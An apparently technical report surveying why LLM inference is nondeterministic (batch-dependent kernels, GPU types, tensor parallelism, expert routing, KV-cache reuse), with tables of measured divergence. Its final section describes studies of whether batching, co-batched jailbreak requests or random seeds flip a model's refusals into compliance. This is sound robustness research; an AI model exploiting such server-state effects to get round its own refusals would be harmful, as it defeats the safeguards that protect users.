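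$$N_S = \sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j} v_j, \qquad D_S = \sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}$$

and the kernel then adds up the $N_S$ and the $D_S$ from all cores and divides one total by the other. With 1,000 cached tokens and four parts, each core handles 250. FlashInfer, a widely used library of attention kernels, makes the parts as large as it can while still keeping every core busy. When more requests arrive, they supply work for the idle cores, the parts can grow, and the additions fall into different groups.

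### The same prompt 1,000 times

Thinking Machines measured nondeterminism in Qwen3-235B, a large open model, by requesting 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 distinct completions, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are true, so this first difference changed only the wording. The 992 must have split many more times after that, since no single text appears more than 78 times among them.

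With batch-invariant kernels, which run more slowly, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence that the differences arose because the calculation method changed with batch size, although the comparison covers only one prompt and one model.

Gond and colleagues ran a more varied test on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They processed 350 chat requests one at a time, repeated them at a load of six requests per second, and compared the first 512 tokens of each pair of replies. Hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference, and some pairs matched throughout. After the first difference, most pairs differed almost completely.

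Small tests of this kind can mislead. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the reply from the batch of 8 differed, starting at token 58. When Verma repeated the series five times, all the replies were the same. vLLM can change the batch after every token, so runs with the same nominal batch size may have used different tensor shapes, which might explain the discrepancy. A test with one prompt can show that replies differ, but not how often.

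### Accuracy and reply length

Yuan and colleagues asked whether such differences change test scores. They ran four open models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics and programming problems, using greedy decoding. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining two types of NVIDIA GPU (A100 and L40S), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Two of the models write long reasoning before they answer. DeepSeek "distilled" these two from its larger R1 model by training them on R1's output.

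The table gives the standard deviation across the 12 configurations on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. For length, the standard deviation is averaged over the problems.

| Model | Accuracy in points, BF16 | FP16 | FP32 | Reply length in tokens, BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 9,190 | 5,990 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 9,349 | 7,822 |
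| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 119 | 50 |

The 9-point figure amounts to fewer than three AIME problems, since each problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 was only 0.8 to 1.6 points. The replies varied much more than accuracy did. In BF16, between 78% and 100% of MATH500 problems, depending on the model, received at least two different replies across the 12 configurations. The range was 36% to 88% in FP16 and 2% to 9% in FP32.

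According to Yuan and colleagues, long reasoning is more vulnerable to numerical nondeterminism because a longer reply contains more tokens that could flip, and because the top two tokens are often nearly tied in reasoning models. In one example, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. After such a flip, the model may follow a different line of reasoning for thousands of tokens and reach a different answer.

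The first flip did not come consistently sooner in the reasoning models, however: in BF16 on MATH500, it came after an average of 65 and 77 tokens in the two reasoning models, and 104 and 38 in the other two. What happens after the flip therefore probably matters more than how early it comes. The test also accounts for part of the contrast in length, because it allowed reasoning models 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048.

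The effect of rounding was less clear with random sampling. At temperature 0.7, with 16 replies per AIME problem, the Qwen-based reasoning model's average accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations in BF16. The standard deviation was still 1.2 points in FP32, where rounding differences are much smaller, so much of the variation was probably ordinary sampling noise.

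Yuan and colleagues also looked at each factor separately by measuring how much the leading token's probability varied before the replies diverged. The A100 gave slightly more variation than the L40S. Four L40S GPUs usually gave more variation than two, but with A100s, two often gave more than four. Batches of 32 tended to give slightly less variation than batches of 8. The researchers held each batch size constant while changing the GPUs, so this result does not mean that a busy server is more repeatable. Accuracy followed no clear pattern in any comparison.

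### Moving to another GPU or another kernel library

Newer measurements show large differences between GPU types. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* compares the A100, L40S and H100, using three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights and four sets of mathematics and science questions. In BF16 with greedy decoding, at least two of the GPUs produced different replies to 31% to 100% of the problems in a set. The replies first differed after 65 to 208 tokens on average. When the GPU stayed the same and only the makeup of the batches changed, 0% to 25% of the compared replies differed.

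GPUs can give different results for the same calculation partly because they split sums differently and partly because their matrix units differ. A common rule for keeping cores busy divides the same sum into 2 parts on the A100 (108 cores), 8 on the L40S (142 cores) and 16 on the H100 (114 cores). In one test of nine matrix products, the A100 and L40S, which share a matrix instruction, gave the same result for every product, while the H100's results all differed from theirs.

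Some software instead times several versions of a kernel on the machine and keeps the fastest. With this procedure, all three GPUs ended up with the same version for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating it on a single A100 changed the version for one shape, because two versions were almost equally fast. A server that tunes its kernels at start-up could therefore compute slightly different numbers after a restart.

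These results fit the margin condition. Moving to another GPU shifted the top-two margin by a median of 0.063, and about 1% of token positions had a margin below 0.1. The researchers used the distributions of margins and shifts to calculate a flip risk per token, and from that the share of replies that would diverge. Across all cases with some divergence, including runs in higher precision, the predicted rate was typically 1.5 times the measured rate. The calculation doesn't account for the clustering of flips, which could explain the overestimate.

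Some of the apparent nondeterminism in the same experiments came from the prompt. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.2 contains the current date, so the prompt changes if a test runs past midnight. Until the researchers held the date constant, this made it look as though the hardware had changed the reply on up to 37.6% of problems.

Software can matter as much as hardware. Verma switched vLLM's attention kernel library from FlashAttention to FlashInfer and kept everything else the same. On 256 school mathematics problems, the switch changed 52% to 55% of Qwen3-8B's replies, 39% of Llama-3.1-8B's and 43% of Mistral-7B's. Repeated runs of Qwen3-8B with the same library differed on fewer than 1%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a gap of about six problems, which is too small to show that either library is better.

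### Splitting a model across GPUs

Operators often divide each layer's weight matrices among several GPUs, which is known as tensor parallelism. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, explain why the number of GPUs then affects the result. For some matrices, each GPU computes complete sums for its own share of the outputs, so the division changes nothing. For others, each of $C$ GPUs holds only part of the input $X$ and of the weights $W$, and the server has to add their contributions:

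$$XW = X_1W_1 + X_2W_2 + \dots + X_CW_C$$

When each layer is split across GPUs, going from two GPUs to eight divides every sum into eight parts instead of two. Putting whole layers on different GPUs doesn't change how the sums are grouped.

Zhang and colleagues tested 12 combinations of batch size and number of GPUs, using random sampling with a fixed seed. Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different replies per AIME problem, so no two configurations produced the same reply. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 9.6. The larger Qwen3-32B, which they could test in only nine configurations, gave nine. Changing only the number of GPUs moved Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME by more than 4 points.

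Batch-invariant kernels alone reduced the number of different replies from 12 to about 8. With one or two GPUs, the reply no longer depended on batch size, but with four or eight it still did. If the two smaller setups give one reply each and the two larger ones give three each, the total is 8, close to the measured 7.87. The remaining variation probably comes from adding up the GPUs' contributions. A common method passes partial totals around a ring, and Gond and colleagues note that its order of addition depends on an entry's position in the batch. This order doesn't affect the sum of two contributions, but four or more can be grouped in several ways, which can change the result.

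### Mixture-of-experts routing

Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which the feed-forward part of a layer consists of many separate networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and uses only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last spot among those chosen, a rounding difference can swap them. The token then passes through different weights, so a tiny error can become a large one before the model chooses its next token.

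Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often the routers in Qwen3-30B-A3B choose different experts when the software changes. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with SGLang, a serving program, and passed the same text through Megatron, a training program. About 10% of the routers' choices differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer.

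The two programs' token probabilities also differed more than they did for Qwen3-8B, a dense model (one without experts). The KL divergence was 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B. When Ma and colleagues forced Megatron to use the same experts as SGLang, the divergence fell to 0.00075, so the different choices of expert caused most of the extra disagreement. But two separate programs probably differ more in their arithmetic than one server does at two levels of load, so these rates may not apply to changes in batch size.

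Verma tested batch size directly, but did not record which experts the models used. Over five repetitions of the series of batches, Qwen3-8B gave one distinct reply, the dense Qwen3-14B and the mixture-of-experts Qwen3-30B-A3B gave two each, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, also a mixture-of-experts model, gave 3.8 on average. The models also differ in size and design, so this is only weak evidence that routing makes replies more sensitive to load. Qwen3-235B, which gave 80 different accounts of Feynman, is also a mixture-of-experts model, and a dense model might have given fewer.

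## Cached versus recomputed keys and values

Even a server that handles one request at a time on one GPU can give different replies to the same prompt, because cached keys and values often differ from recomputed ones in their last digits.

### Three ways to compute the same key

Suppose a chatbot's reply contains the token "Paris" and the user then asks a follow-up question. The next prompt repeats the whole conversation. The server first computed the key for "Paris" during decode, when it was processing one token of the conversation at a time. If that key is still in memory, the server can reuse it. Otherwise it recomputes the key during prefill, along with the keys for perhaps 3,000 other tokens.

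The weights are the same either way, but the server usually groups the additions differently for one row than for 3,000, so the last digits of the results can change. From the second layer on, the token's vector may differ too, because it depends on sums in the earlier layers.

Chunked prefill adds a third possibility, in which the same prompt can go through the model in different pieces depending on how busy the server is. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) describes how the server limits the number of tokens per step, gives each running request its next decode token, and fills the remaining space with a chunk of a waiting prompt. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the chunk has 2,000 tokens when 48 requests are running and 1,800 when 248 are running.

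Attention results are also sensitive to where the cached part of a prompt ends. *Batch Invariant Kernels Deterministic LLM Inference* gives an example based on a vLLM kernel that sums over cached and new tokens separately, in blocks of up to 32. With 80 cached tokens and 48 new ones, the kernel uses three blocks for the cached tokens (32, 32 and 16) and two for the new ones (32 and 16). If all 128 tokens are new, it uses four blocks of 32, so the additions are grouped differently.

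In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) counted how often such changes leave the logits identical. They ran two open models in BF16 on one H200 GPU, using the default settings of vLLM and SGLang. The table shows how many pairs of logit vectors matched in every bit.

| What changed | Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM | Llama-3.1-8B, SGLang | Gemma 3 4B, vLLM | Gemma 3 4B, SGLang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunk size | 49 of 90 | 50 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 42 of 90 |
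| Decode or prefill | 53 of 384 | 59 of 384 | 5 of 384 | 5 of 384 |
| Prefix reused or recomputed | 3 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 2 of 14 |

A mismatch here means that at least one bit differs among more than 100,000 logits, so most of these mismatches would not change the chosen token. But wherever the top two tokens in a reply have nearly equal logits, the model may choose the other one when the server reuses its cache.

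### How earlier requests change a reply

*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) reports that prefix caching is on by default in vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. *TraceLab* (2026) found that the coding agents Claude and Codex read about 96% of their prompt tokens from the cache. In one session, the server dropped the stored keys and values after the user had been idle for ten minutes, and the next request needed a long fresh prefill. The pause therefore changed the arithmetic used to process the conversation, though the text was the same.

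In the production traffic that *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) analyses, most requests reused cached keys and values for either almost none of their prompt or nearly all of it.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, tested what happens when a server recomputes the keys and values for text the model wrote. Matteson stopped Qwen2.5-7B partway through mathematics solutions, at tokens where the top two candidates were close. The model then continued greedily for 32 tokens, either from the cache left by the original decoding or after receiving the same text as a new prompt. Recomputing changed the continuation at 22.8% of these points. Resuming from the cache a second time changed it at 7.9%, partly because vLLM batched the requests slightly differently each time. A smaller run with batch-invariant kernels showed neither kind of difference, so the differences came from how the kernels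 sum numbers.

### Eighty tool-use episodes

In *Same Request, Different Answer*, Patodiya (2026) measured how cache reuse affects an agent, sending the server one request at a time to remove the effect of batching. The test used 80 episodes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in which a model follows a user's instructions by calling tools in a simulated environment. An episode takes about ten requests, and each one repeats the whole transcript so far. Patodiya ran the episodes with greedy decoding on vLLM and on llama.cpp, a program popular for running quantized models on consumer hardware, using open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. The KV cache stayed in 16 bits even when the weights had fewer.

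With prefix reuse off, the two runs of every episode matched on all 277,280 tokens and on the probability reported for each, across all ten combinations of model, weight format and program. This rules out sampling, batching and unordered additions as causes of any differences that appeared with reuse on.

Turning on reuse of cached keys and values changed between 36% and 91% of episodes, depending on the combination. Patodiya uses the term "path divergence" for cases where the same request gets different outputs from cached and recomputed keys and values. An episode counts as divergent if any token differs or if the agent makes a different number of requests. The two vLLM combinations, both in BF16, diverged on 62.5% and 53.8% of episodes, so the effect is not limited to llama.cpp.

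For Qwen2.5-7B on llama.cpp, Patodiya repeated the comparison with the episodes in ten random orders, starting a fresh server for each. The divergence rates in the table are averages over those orders. The margin figures come from one additional run with the episodes in their original order.

| Weights | Episodes that diverged | Median change in the top-two margin | Tokens with a margin below 0.1 |
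|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% | 0.028 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 59.5% | 0.10 | 0.5% |
| 4-bit | 82.5% | 0.16 | 0.6% |
| 3-bit | 77.1% | 0.14 | 0.6% |

Every quantized format diverged more than the 16-bit model in all ten orders. The 3-bit format diverged slightly less than the 4-bit one, but with only 80 episodes, the difference could have arisen by chance from the choice of tasks.

At 16 bits, single requests diverged much less often than whole episodes. Using the cache changed 3.5% of the 16-bit model's replies to 200 school mathematics problems, each sent as a single request. At that rate, ten independent requests would have a 30% chance of at least one change, not far from the 37.4% measured for whole episodes. This calculation is only a rough guide, because it fits the 4-bit model badly. That model's replies changed on about 45% of the problems, which would imply divergence in nearly every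 episode.

### Why the quantized models diverged more

Quantization could increase divergence by making near-ties more common or by making the cache change the logits more. Patodiya's measurements suggest that larger changes in the logits are responsible. The share of tokens with a margin below 0.1 hardly changed between formats, while the typical change in the margin grew about fivefold.

Under the margin condition, flips should be common at small margins and rare at large ones. The 4-bit results follow that pattern closely. The table shows how many tokens flipped when the server used the cache instead of recomputing, for each range of margins in the recomputed run. It counts only the first flip in each episode.

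| Top-two margin | Flips | Positions | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| 0.01 to 0.03 | 3 | 6 | 50% |
| 0.03 to 0.1 | 14 | 33 | 42% |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 22 | 90 | 24% |
| 0.3 to 1 | 20 | 246 | 8% |
| 1 to 3 | 4 | 629 | 0.6% |
| Above 3 | 0 | 8,038 | 0% |

Overall, 65 of 9,045 positions (0.7%) flipped. Felicio's small-error formula gives about 0.5% if the density of margins near zero is 0.06 per logit and the median change of 0.16 is used in place of the average. The average is probably higher than the median, which would bring the estimate closer to the observed rate.

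The larger changes could come from the rounded weights or from the way llama.cpp computes with them. To distinguish these, Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, which kept the rounded values almost exactly but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit kernels. Over four orders of the episodes, path divergence fell from 81.9% for the ordinary 4-bit model to 33.4% for the converted one, compared with 37.5% for the original 16-bit model. The median change in the margin fell from 0.16 to 0.027, almost the same as in the original 16-bit model.

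The rounded weights therefore seem to contribute little to the extra divergence, and most of it comes from the quantized execution path. The test is too small to show that the converted model and the 16-bit model are equally sensitive to the cache, since the converted model's sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 18 points lower to 10 points higher. The rounded weights still affected the answers a great deal. With the cache off, the converted model behaved differently from the original 16-bit model in 77 of 80 episodes.

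Two features of llama.cpp's kernels could explain the sensitivity. On the RTX 4090 that Patodiya used, llama.cpp multiplies quantized weights with one kernel when it processes up to eight tokens at once and with another when it processes more. Keys from decode and keys from a long prefill therefore come from different kernels. Both kernels also round the activations to 8 bits before multiplying. If the rounding levels are 0.1 apart, an activation of 0.2499 rounds to 0.2 and one of 0.2501 rounds to 0.3, so a difference of 0.0002 becomes a difference of 0.1. The 16-bit kernels also change with the number of tokens, but they don't round the activations to 8 bits.

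Patodiya did not test the activation rounding and the kernel switch separately, but a finding about a different 8-bit scheme suggests that the rounding may matter more. *The Integer Alibi* (2026) calculated the largest whole-number sums in the matrix products of two models, with 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and found that they stayed below 2²⁴ in every layer. FP32 represents every whole number in that range exactly, so the sums are the same in any order, and switching kernels can only matter in the steps around them, such as applying the scales. This argument covers only part of llama.cpp's arithmetic, because llama.cpp gives each small block of numbers its own scale and adds the blocks in floating point.

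The conversion test covered only the 4-bit format of one model. A similar test of the 8-bit format would show whether the rise from 37% to 60% has the same source. Patodiya ran vLLM only with 16-bit weights, so it is also unknown whether quantized kernels in other programs amplify the effect.

### Deterministic, but not reproducible

Path divergence is a difference between cached and recomputed output. Users may also see run-to-run divergence, where repeating the same series of requests gives different results even though prefix reuse is on both times. In Patodiya's original runs, this affected 9% to 78% of episodes.

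On llama.cpp, most of it came from a second cache. Besides reusing the prefix of the previous request, the server keeps whole conversation states in main memory. For a new request, it looks for the stored state that shares the longest prefix with the prompt. The developers introduced this server-level prompt cache in October 2025, and it is on by default.

Patodiya ran the 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B through the 80 episodes twice in a row on one server. With the server-level cache on, 31 episodes differed between the two passes, compared with 1 when it was off. That one was the first episode, which began with an empty cache in the first pass and with leftovers from the first pass in the second. Running all 80 episodes between the two passes, with prefix reuse disabled for that run, raised the count from 31 to 62 when the server-level cache was on and changed nothing when it was off.

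The figure of 31 comes from running the episodes in one fixed order. In five random orders, on another machine of the same type, between 20% and 29% of episodes differed. vLLM has no such second cache, but it keeps stored prefixes for as long as the server runs. Two passes on separate fresh servers matched on all 80 episodes, while two passes on the same server differed on 7 episodes in one session and 22 in another.

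Patodiya found that this variation depends entirely on what the server has stored, although it looks random to a user. The server answered each of 100 mathematics problems twice from cache and twice by recomputing, starting from the same restored state each time. Each method repeated its own replies exactly in three separate sessions for each weight format, but the two methods disagreed on 2 problems at 16 bits, 43 at 8 bits, 43 at 4 bits and 60 at 3 bits.

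These results separate two properties that the word "deterministic" can blur. Let $F(x, s)$ be the reply to request $x$ when the server is in state $s$, which includes the contents of its caches. The server is deterministic given its state if the same $x$ and $s$ always produce the same reply. It is reproducible from the request alone if

$$F(x, s) = F(x, s')$$

for any two states $s$ and $s'$ that it can reach. The servers in Patodiya's controlled tests had the first property but not the second. Qin and colleagues use "deterministic" for a strict version of the second: whenever the prompt and the starting state of the sampler are the same, the logits must match bit for bit, whatever else the server is doing or has done.

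Users rarely know the state of a server's caches when they send a request. llama.cpp reports how many tokens it took from the cache, but the version of vLLM that Patodiya tested left that field empty. An operator can repeat a test run exactly by resetting the caches before each run and sending requests one at a time. But the result applies to the model running with freshly reset caches, and a server that has handled months of other people's traffic may answer differently.

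In Patodiya's tests, turning off llama.cpp's server-level cache while keeping prefix reuse raised the average time per request by 5%. Recomputing every prompt tripled the average time. Only recomputation, or kernels that make cached and fresh values equal, also removes path divergence.

### Swapping the caches

Patodiya's experiments changed how the server reached its answer, while Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, intervened directly on the stored keys and values. Lorup used a 14-billion-parameter model derived from Qwen2.5 that writes three separate lines of reasoning, merges them and then answers. On 200 graduate-level science questions, Lorup stopped the model just before the merge, when the text was about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens long. The model then continued either from the cache it had built while writing or from a new cache made by prefilling the same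 tokens in one go.

In BF16, 166 of the 200 continuations differed, as did 49 final answers, 20 of which changed between right and wrong. The first difference came a median of 88 tokens after the restart and never at the first token. Exact copies of each cache always gave identical continuations, so the differences came from how the model had built the cache.

Lorup then repeated the comparison in FP32 on the same 200 texts, building one cache token by token and the other in a single prefill. None of the continuations differed, although with 200 texts the true rate could still be as high as about 2%. The two caches still differed, but by too little to change a token in these texts. Their relative difference fell from about 0.012 in BF16 to about 0.000004 in FP32, and the typical largest change in any logit fell from 0.44 to 0.0001.

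The transplant experiment used BF16. Lorup took a text for which the two caches led to different continuations, and replaced the keys and values in all 48 layers of one cache with those of the other. Everything else stayed the same, including the logits for the next token. If the difference came from the cache, the continuation should follow the transplanted cache. It did so in both directions for all 24 texts whose continuations differed. Lorup repeated the experiment on a later version of the model with 48 texts, chosen without looking at whether their continuations differed. They differed for 43 texts, and all 43 followed the transplanted cache. Across both experiments, the transplant changed nothing for the 13 texts whose continuations already agreed.

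This is direct evidence that tiny differences in stored keys and values are enough to redirect a long reply. It does not identify the operation that first caused the differences. It also does not show whether keys or values matter more, because Lorup always swapped both. The evidence is limited to two models from one unusual family, run on one type of GPU.

Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, had earlier reached a similar conclusion by elimination. They compared ordinary decoding with a cache-free version that recomputed the whole text for every new token. The outputs still differed after they copied the vectors that one version passed between its layers into the other version, so they inferred that the difference was in the cache.

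Their measurements of the effect's size are harder to interpret. In FP16, all 31,500 pairs of outputs from three models with 2 to 7 billion weights differed, and the average KL divergence between the two versions' token probabilities was above 10. But more than half of the pairs differed at the first generated token, so most of the divergence probably reflects the different wording that followed rather than rounding. In a separate FP32 test of 600 problems per model, no tokens changed, which agrees with Lorup's result.

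### Different text, similar accuracy

Chodavarapu and Xu also claim that the cache shifts accuracy in a consistent direction. In eight of their nine combinations of model and decoding method, the models solved significantly more mathematics problems with the cache than without it. However, accuracy was only 1% to 7%, partly because they cut replies off after 128 tokens, which is often too short for a worked solution. A small difference in format or length could therefore affect whether the run with or without the cache finished an answer, so the result is weak evidence about normal deployment.

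Other paired tests show changes in both directions. Verma tested three models with vLLM's prefix cache on and off, each on five sets of 200 school mathematics problems. The table shows those results beside the results from Patodiya's largest mathematics test, which had 500 problems, and from Lorup's science questions.

| Test | Replies that differed | Right only when recomputed | Right only when cached |
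|---|---|---|---|
| Verma, Qwen3-8B | 46.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Verma, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| Verma, Qwen3.5-9B | 33.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Patodiya, 4-bit Qwen2.5-7B | 45.4% | 0.6% | 1.8% |
| Lorup, 14B model in BF16 | 83.0% | 5.5% | 4.5% |

None of these tests found a clear net change in accuracy. Across all of Patodiya's mathematics tests, cached and recomputed runs differed in correctness in 20 of 1,300 comparisons, with only the cached run correct in 13 and only the recomputed run correct in 7. The net gain from caching was 0.46 percentage points, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.15 to a gain of 1.15. The results from the agent episodes were inconclusive because the models succeeded in only 1% to 19% of them.

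Scoring errors can also look like an effect of the cache. Patodiya's first scoring program accepted only one answer format and marked between 13% and 37% of the recomputed replies wrong solely because of their format. This made answers appear to change between right and wrong about four times as often as they did.

Pape and colleagues also found that turning off prefix caching did not consistently raise or lower scores. On 198 science questions, the score of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B rose by 3.5 points (a net seven questions) in Ollama and fell by 0.5 points (a net one question) in llama.cpp. None of these experiments used harmful requests.

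## Refusal when only the batch or the random seed changes

Numerical noise can also turn a refusal into compliance, or the reverse, when the weights and the prompt are fixed, though it seems to do so rarely. Most of the evidence comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), which combines four linked studies of small open models. All four used greedy decoding in vLLM and compared replies to the same prompt under different batch conditions. *Safety in Batches?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a different kind of batching, in which a user puts several questions into one prompt and so changes the model's input.

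### Safety labels and exam answers

Kadadekar began with three models of 1 to 3 billion weights, two from the Llama 3.2 family and one from Qwen2.5. Each model answered the same prompts alone and in batches of 2 to 32. An automatic scorer labelled every reply, and a label flipped if it differed between a prompt's batched and unbatched replies. Multiple-choice exam questions, labelled right or wrong, served as a capability control because batching might disturb every kind of answer equally. Safety labels flipped in 0.51% of comparisons and capability labels in 0.14%.

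Some safety labels in this study concern something other than refusal. According to *Technical Report 138 v2* (2026), a longer account of the same work, the safety prompts included plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and questions that test for social bias and common false beliefs. The report also describes a repeat with 187 prompts per model, selected because they seemed likely to flip, in which batching changed the text of roughly 7% to 11% of replies but only 1.68% of safety labels. The label flip rate was 3.1% on the false-belief questions, 2.6% on the bias questions and 1.1% on jailbreaks. Plain harmful requests produced no flips in 390 comparisons, although these covered only 26 different prompts.

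### Why the first result shrank

The scorer detected refusals by searching each reply for about 15 typical patterns. When batching changed the wording of a refusal, the scorer could miss the new version and record compliance. It also missed "can't" when the model wrote it with a curly apostrophe, which created five false flips on one prompt.

A reviewer then read 63 candidate flips and found that the model's behaviour had really changed in 17 of them, or 27%. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Conclusive Report 138-143* (2026), another report on these studies, multiplies that share by an automatic flip rate of about 0.6% to get a corrected rate of 0.16%, with a range of 0.10% to 0.24%. Starting from 0.51% instead would give about 0.14%, no higher than the rate for exam answers. The scorer marked exam answers by their letter alone, so a change of wording was much less likely to cause an error there.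 Scoring errors could therefore explain much of the apparent excess of safety flips. But the correction relies on one reviewer's judgement, which no second reviewer has checked.

The results also depended on which models were tested. Kadadekar repeated the comparison on a different GPU with 15 models of 0.36 to 3.8 billion weights, including the original three. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026) gives the results for each group.

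| Models | Safety labels that flipped | Capability labels that flipped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original three, first study | 0.51% | 0.14% | 3.7 |
| Seven models, including the original three | 0.63% | 0.47% | 1.36 |
| Eight additional models | 0.85% | 1.09% | 0.78 |
| All 15 | 0.75% | 0.80% | 0.94 |

The excess disappeared because exam answers flipped more often in the larger set, not because safety labels flipped less often. Nobody reviewed these flips by hand, so the safety figures probably still count many reworded refusals as flips.

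Safety flip rates ranged from zero in TinyLlama to 2.39% in phi-2. A low rate is not always a good sign, because a model that seldom refuses has few refusals that batching could change. The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often batching changed its text at all, with a correlation of 0.91. Some correlation is inevitable, because a safety label can change only if the text does. The type of safety training did not predict the flip rate once every type had at least three models. An earlier analysis had found a link, but three of its four training types had only one model each.

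Larger models may be more stable. In the Qwen2.5 family, the safety flip rate fell from 0.98% at 1.5 billion weights to 0.68% at 3 billion, 0.47% at 7 billion and 0.30% at 14 billion. Wider margins in larger models could explain this decline, but the comparison includes only one model of each size, and the raw replies from the two largest were lost when the cloud session ended.

Across the 15 models, 159 flips were from compliance to refusal and 81 were from refusal to compliance. In the first study, 26 flips made the reply less safe and 18 made it safer, a split that could easily arise by chance. The direction therefore seems to depend on the models, and perhaps on the hardware. The net shift was small. In the first study, the models complied with 36.5% of harmful prompts when they processed them alone and 36.8% when they processed them in batches.

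### Other people's requests in the batch

Gond and colleagues pointed out that most kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the other rows in the batch contain. There is therefore little reason to expect that an attacker could weaken refusal for other users by flooding a shared server with jailbreaks.

Kadadekar tested the possibility on the original three models, with 468 safety prompts each. The server received each prompt alone and together with seven others, which were harmless requests, jailbreaks, a mixture of the two, or prompts from a refusal test. Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 143* (2026) found that refusal rates for prompts sent with others differed from the rate for prompts sent alone by at most 1.06 percentage points, and no difference was statistically significant. The test could reliably detect only effects of 4.7 points or more, so a smaller effect remains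 possible.

The few flips that did occur mostly made replies less safe. Kadadekar reports that 28 of 31 flips went in that direction with three of the four kinds of neighbour, and 8 of 11 with the fourth, refusal-test prompts, for a total of 36 of 42. The flips are not independent, because every condition used the same solo replies for comparison and one fragile prompt could count several times. The content of the neighbours does not seem to be the cause, since harmless neighbours gave nearly the same proportion (8 of 9) as jailbreaks (9 of 10). The lab retracted the first version of its report, which had called the result a "clean null" without mentioning that most flips made replies less safe.

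A more serious weakness is that vLLM's scheduler controls which requests are processed together. Timing data confirmed the intended shared batch in only 2,466 of 11,151 cases (22.1%). In the rest, the server may have processed the prompt alone or with only some of the intended requests, which would hide part of any real effect.

### Flips that disappear with batch-invariant kernels

The fourth study tested whether the batch-dependent order of addition causes these flips. Kadadekar took 55 comparisons in which a label had flipped in the first study and repeated them on an H100 GPU. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 labels flipped again and 25 replies changed in wording. With batch-invariant kernels, no label flipped and all 55 replies were identical to those produced when the prompts were run alone. If both kinds of kernel were equally likely to produce a flip, the probability of a 22-to-0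 split would be less than one in a million.

This is strong evidence about the cause of these particular flips, but it doesn't show how common they are, because Kadadekar chose prompts that had flipped before. Few of the flips involved refusal. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 138 Study D Addendum* (2026) lists 10 flips on bias questions, 8 on false-belief questions and 4 on jailbreaks. In 14 of the 22, the batched reply was safer. The other 33 comparisons did not flip again with standard kernels, perhaps because the first study ran on a laptop GPU, which rounds differently.

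### What a rate of 0.16% means

A rate of 0.16% is about one change in 625 comparisons, so someone who sends a single harmful request is very unlikely to get a different decision because of the batch. The risk falls mostly on requests that the model refuses by a thin margin.

Suppose a large service receives 100 million requests a day and 1% of them resemble the safety prompts in these studies. At the same rate of 0.16%, about 1,600 replies a day would switch between refusal and compliance compared with what the model would have given if it had run each request alone. If the switches split as they did across the 15 models, about 540 would be from refusal to compliance and about 1,060 from compliance to refusal.

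This example applies a rate from three very small models to a commercial service, though nobody has shown that the rate holds there. At this rate, one or two decisions would change in 1,000 prompts, which a tester would hardly notice.

### Random sampling changes more refusals

Most chat services sample their replies at random, which changes refusal decisions much more often than numerical noise does. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 replies.

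The table shows the share of requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds at a given temperature.

| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
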